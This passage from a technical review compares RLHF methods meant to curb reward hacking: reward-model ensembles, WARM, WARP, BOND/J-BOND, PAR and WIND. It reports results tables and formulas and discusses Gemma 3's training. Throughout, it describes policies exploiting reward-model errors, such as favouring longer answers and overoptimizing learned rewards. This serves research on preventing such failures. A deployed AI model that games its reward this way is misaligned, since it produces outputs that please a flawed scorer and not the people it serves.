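Disagreement among the reward models did not reliably reveal these tricks either. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement reflects uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but understates it for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push the policy toward bad answers that all the models score highly because they share the same false generalization. In these experiments, the simple mean usually did about as well as the conservative rules, unlike in the study by Coste and colleagues. This may be because Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which affect each model differently, while Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks.

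Two later papers fit this explanation. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reproduces the benefit of ensembles with much smaller reward models, but the benefit shrinks when fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces reward hacking if the individual reward models are unbiased, meaning their errors cancel out on average. If the models share a flawed preference, adding more does not remove it.

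### How WARM did in later tests

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, EPPO, with WARM and other alternatives. EPPO penalizes a policy when the activity in its final layer differs too much from that of the SFT model. They trained Llama3-8B policies and used GPT-4 to compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won against each alternative, so a lower number is better for that alternative. EPPO tied or lost the rest.

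| Reward used by EPPO's opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 64 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 48 | 63 | 45 | 56 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 59 | 64 | 49 | 40 |
| WARM | 56 | 57 | 53 | 43 |
| InfoRM | 40 | 48 | 39 | 38 |

WARM did better than a single reward model and the mean ensemble on all four tasks, which supports the original finding with different models and a different judge. It did better than each of the conservative ensembles on two tasks and worse on the other two. InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard information that is irrelevant to preferences, did better than WARM on every task, though Miao was also InfoRM's first author. These comparisons are indirect because the methods were compared with EPPO and not with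 each other, and a gap of a few points may not mean much.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) introduces another newer reward model, SMORM-F. Policies trained with it won 75.7% of comparisons against those trained with a standard reward model and 69.5% against those trained with GRM, another robust design. With more training data, the win rates were 71.3% and 65.7%. None of these figures compares SMORM-F with WARM.

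Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They averaged five reward models based on Gemma2-2B, a small open Google model, and used the result to train a policy of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a correction for length. The WARM policy won 60.7% of comparisons, while a policy trained with a single reward model won 0.1%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the WARM policy scored 4.73, the SFT model 4.56 and the single-reward policy 1.93.

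The collapse makes WARM's advantage look especially large. Fu and colleagues used a weak KL penalty in this comparison. In a separate experiment, they found that a stronger penalty improved the win rate of a policy trained with a single reward model. They also did not test a prediction ensemble.

Their own method, PAR, won 70.8% on AlpacaEval and scored 5.06 on MT-Bench with just one reward model. It leaves the reward model unchanged and transforms its score:

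reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

Here y_ref is an answer from the SFT model. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's answer to the SFT model's. It cannot exceed 1, so the policy gains less and less from raising an already high score. Even rescaling the score by the lowest and highest values seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%, also above WARM's. Since WARM produces a score and PAR transforms one, a developer could use both, but Fu and colleagues did not test the combination.

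## Can a policy gain more reward without drifting too far?

WARM improves the reward model, whereas WARP and BOND change how the policy learns from it. Both aim for more reward at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and both achieved this in experiments with Google's Gemma 7B. However, the experiments measured the gain with the same reward model used to train the policies, without a separate control reward. They are therefore better evidence of efficient optimization than of resistance to reward hacking. Google later used versions of WARM, WARP and BOND to train Gemma 3, but its report on that model includes no tests of how much each one contributed.

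### A moving anchor

The usual KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed anchor, the SFT model. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, replaced it with a moving average of the policy's own parameters, updated after every training step:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the anchor moves 1% of the way toward the policy at each step, so it would cover half the distance to a fixed policy in about 69 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move.

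With the fixed anchor, the result depended heavily on the penalty's strength, β. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and Ramé and colleagues stopped the run. The reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β = 0.1 and about −0.46 with β = 0.01. Only the difference between these two values matters. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 reached a higher reward than either, but at low KL divergence it did no better than the fixed anchor with β = 0.01.

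### Merging policies without shrinking them

WARP trains several policies from the same starting model, each with its own moving anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. Merging the policies relies, as WARM does, on the fact that networks fine-tuned from the same model usually still work when their weights are combined.

Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs made to the starting parameters. Researchers call such a change a task vector. A plain average of two task vectors of equal length is shorter than either one unless they point the same way, so it pulls the merged model back toward the start. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) avoids this by following an arc between them:

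θ_merged = θ_start + [ sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] · δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] · δ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the task vectors, and λ sets their weights, which are equal at λ = 0.5. If δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 1), the vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length √0.5 ≈ 0.71. SLERP gives each a weight of sin 45° / sin 90° ≈ 0.71, so the result is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

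The example is close to what happened in practice. Ramé and colleagues applied SLERP separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers and found angles of about 90° and nearly equal lengths. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40° to 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning produces more varied changes because each policy learns from its own answers instead of imitating the same reference answers.

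The policy merged with SLERP earned more reward than either original policy, at a slightly higher KL divergence. Plain averaging mostly lowered the KL divergence. In the example above, both merges point in the same direction and differ only in length, so stretching the plain average should make it behave much like SLERP. When Ramé and colleagues tried this, the two methods performed similarly at low KL divergence, but SLERP did better when it was high.

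### Moving back and starting again

WARP then moves the merged model part of the way back to the starting model:

θ_new = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

Ramé and colleagues usually set η = 0.3, which keeps 30% of the change. In their measurements, KL divergence was close to proportional to η, while reward rose quickly at first and then flattened as η increased. A model with 30% of the change therefore had about 30% of the KL divergence but kept more than 30% of the reward gain.

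Varying η from 0 to 1 gives a series of models with different balances between reward and KL divergence. These models had a better trade-off than the checkpoints from the original training runs, and merging more policies, up to the five tested, improved the trade-off further. Moving a single policy back toward its starting point helped much less, and first averaging four checkpoints from that policy's run made no difference.

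The new model becomes the starting point for another round of training, merging and moving back. Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies each and compared the results with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. An answer scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 if it was slightly better, better or much better than Mixtral's. Ties scored 0, and worse answers got negative scores. The step counts in the table are totals across all the reinforcement learning runs needed to reach each model.

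| Model | Total training steps | Average score against Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's release | – | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 9,000 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.17 |

The score stopped improving after the third round, which had taken about five times as many steps as the single run. The comparison doesn't include a single run of the same total length, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than merging. Only training needs the extra compute, because the final model is the same size as any other Gemma 7B. Ramé and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a bug", since it lets developers turn more compute into better alignment.

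On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the third-round model scored 66.8, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1. It also beat Gemma 1.1 on five other benchmarks, by between 1.2 points on general knowledge and 6.4 on a coding test. Answers to these tests can be checked without a reward model, so the gains don't come from reward hacking. But Gemma 1.1 was trained differently, and the comparison leaves out the unmerged policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

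### Signs of reward hacking in WARP

The WARM experiments used a stronger reward model as a control. For WARP, Ramé and colleagues trained with the largest reward model they had, so they had no stronger one to check it against. They acknowledge that the model's scores reflect human preferences accurately only while the policy stays close to the SFT model.

They did find one sign of reward hacking. Answers grew longer as the KL divergence rose, and third-round models wrote longer answers than first-round models at the same KL divergence. A better trade-off between reward and KL divergence can therefore come partly from exploiting a preference for length, even when the KL divergence is low.

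Subtracting a small length penalty from the reward made the answers much shorter. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it also reduced length, and the merged model had a better balance of reward and KL divergence. However, a developer can penalize a bias only after noticing it.

### Learning to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling makes each answer N times as expensive. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, trained a policy to produce similar answers in a single attempt. Their method starts from a formula for the probability that best-of-N returns a given answer. Let p be the answer's reward quantile, the share of the SFT model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. In the continuous case, where no two answers tie, the formula is

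π_best-of-N(y) = π_SFT(y) · N · p^(N−1)

Any of the N samples could be the winner, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. With N = 4, the SFT model's probabilities change as follows:

- For an answer at p = 0.1, the factor is 4 · 0.1³ = 0.004, so it becomes 250 times rarer.
- At p = 0.5, the factor is 4 · 0.5³ = 0.5, so a median answer becomes half as likely.
- At p = 0.9, the factor is 4 · 0.9³ ≈ 2.92, so a good answer becomes almost three times as likely.

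No answer can become more than N times as likely. Real text requires a correction because a model can write the same answer twice, but Sessa and colleagues found that the correction made little difference in practice.

The formula also connects best-of-N to ordinary RLHF. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_SFT(y) · exp( r(y)/β ). If the reward is log p and β = 1/(N − 1), the exponential becomes p^(N−1), and the result is the best-of-N distribution. Choosing N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, which is β = 1/3 for best-of-4 and a much weaker β = 1/15 for best-of-16.

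The logarithm mainly rewards the policy for avoiding bad answers. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59.

### From BOND to J-BOND

To train the policy, BOND needs a measure of how far the policy is from the best-of-N distribution. KL divergence gives two options because it is not symmetric. Minimizing KL(π_best-of-N ‖ π) amounts to supervised training on answers that best-of-N selects. It encourages the policy to cover all of them, but can make it spread probability over too many answers. Minimizing KL(π ‖ π_best-of-N) is a form of reinforcement learning that favours the most likely answers, but can leave the policy's answers with too little variety.

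Sessa and colleagues used a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. They tested it on XSum news summaries, with a textual entailment classifier as the reward. Training with equal weights reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone did not reduce both.

A large N would still require many samples for every prompt. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by training repeatedly for a small N. Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, and ten rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-1,024. Each round uses the policy from the previous round as its anchor and tries to improve on it. On XSum, this repeated version had about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as training directly for a larger N.

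J-BOND, the practical version, replaces the separate rounds with a moving-average anchor like WARP's. For each prompt, it samples one answer from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy learns to imitate the better anchor answer. If the policy's answer scores below both anchor answers, it receives a reward of −log 16 ≈ −2.77. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

This crude signal approximates log p. A median answer (p = 0.5) has a 25% chance of losing to both anchor answers, so its expected reward is 0.25 · (−2.77) ≈ −0.69, which equals log 0.5. At p = 0.1, the expected reward is −2.25, close to log 0.1 ≈ −2.30.

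On Gemma 7B, J-BOND earned more reward at a given KL divergence than standard RLHF did with any of four penalty strengths. With Google's Gemini as the judge, its average score against Mixtral was 0.07, compared with 0.04 for standard RLHF, on the same scale from −1.5 to 1.5. J-BOND scored 54.2 on GSM8K, compared with 45.4 for standard RLHF, and led by 0.8 to 4.6 points on three other benchmarks. Sessa and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method. The preference gain was small, and as with WARP, no control reward measured whether J-BOND reduced reward hacking.

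### Do ranks prevent reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture, without testing it directly, that BOND resists reward hacking better than standard RLHF. They reason that its reward depends only on how answers rank, and that the logarithm in the reward gives little extra credit for moving from a good answer to an excellent one.

Using ranks removes the effect of extreme scores. Suppose a reward model gives most answers between 0 and 5 points but mistakenly gives a meaningless one 50. Standard RLHF would push the policy strongly toward the meaningless answer. BOND gives that answer a reward of log 1 = 0, barely more than the second-best answer gets. The PAR method of Fu and colleagues, which also limits the benefit of very high scores, worked well against reward hacking, so this protection probably helps somewhat.

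But the meaningless answer still ranks first, and best-of-N returns it whenever it is sampled. If a reward model consistently ranks padded answers above concise ones, converting its scores to ranks preserves the mistake. Best-of-N sampling uses only ranks, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score still fell once N became large enough. A policy that imitates best-of-N perfectly would show the same decline.

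Repetition also weakens the limit on how much more likely an answer can become. One round of best-of-2 can at most double an answer's probability, but ten rounds can multiply it by up to 1,024. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N causes overoptimization. They present not having to choose N in advance as an advantage of J-BOND, but the developer must then decide when to stop, and can't detect overoptimization from the training reward because it keeps rising.

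*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) supports this concern with a mathematical result. When best-of-N is repeated indefinitely without any pull back toward the original model, the policy converges to one that no other policy can beat more than half the time, according to the reward model. Such a policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, even when those scores are wrong. Mixing in some of the original model at every round prevents this. J-BOND adds a KL penalty, but it measures distance from the moving anchor, which drifts away from the SFT model.

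Yang and colleagues also call repeated BOND "prohibitively expensive" because every round requires several samples per prompt. Their alternative, WIND, needs two samples per prompt and a judgment of which is better. The criticism applies less to J-BOND, which needs three samples per prompt, than to the version of BOND that Sessa and colleagues used on XSum, which needs 16.

Yang and colleagues compared WIND with their own variant of J-BOND over three rounds of training on Llama-3-8B. On MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4, WIND scored 8.20 and the J-BOND variant scored 7.78. On GSM8K, they scored 77.2 and 76.1. WIND's MT-Bench score rose from round to round, while the variant's fell slightly. The original J-BOND might have scored differently.

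### What Google used in Gemma

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a final reinforcement learning phase based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP, but does not explain the improvements. This phase accompanied distillation from a larger model. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code the model wrote and from checking its answers to mathematics problems. Training on code and mathematics therefore did not depend only on learned estimates of human preferences.

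The references in *Mashup Learning* (2026), a paper on speeding up fine-tuning by reusing old checkpoints, list Ferret as the tenth author of the Gemma 2 report and the second author of the Gemma 3 report. This change may reflect a growing role.

Gemma 3 performed much better than Gemma 2. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the 27-billion-parameter version had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size. That difference implies that Gemma 3 would win about 66% of direct comparisons. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Gemma 3 scored 89.0, up from 55.6 for Gemma 2.

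Google had also changed the model's architecture, pretraining data and other parts of its training, so these gains can't be credited to WARM, WARP or BOND. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* includes ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time. They cover attention layers, long inputs, the size of the teacher model and image processing, but none of them removes weight averaging or BOND.

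Google DeepMind describes a "similar post-training approach" for Gemma 4, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. The description doesn't name WARM, WARP or BOND, so it doesn't show which of them Google kept.
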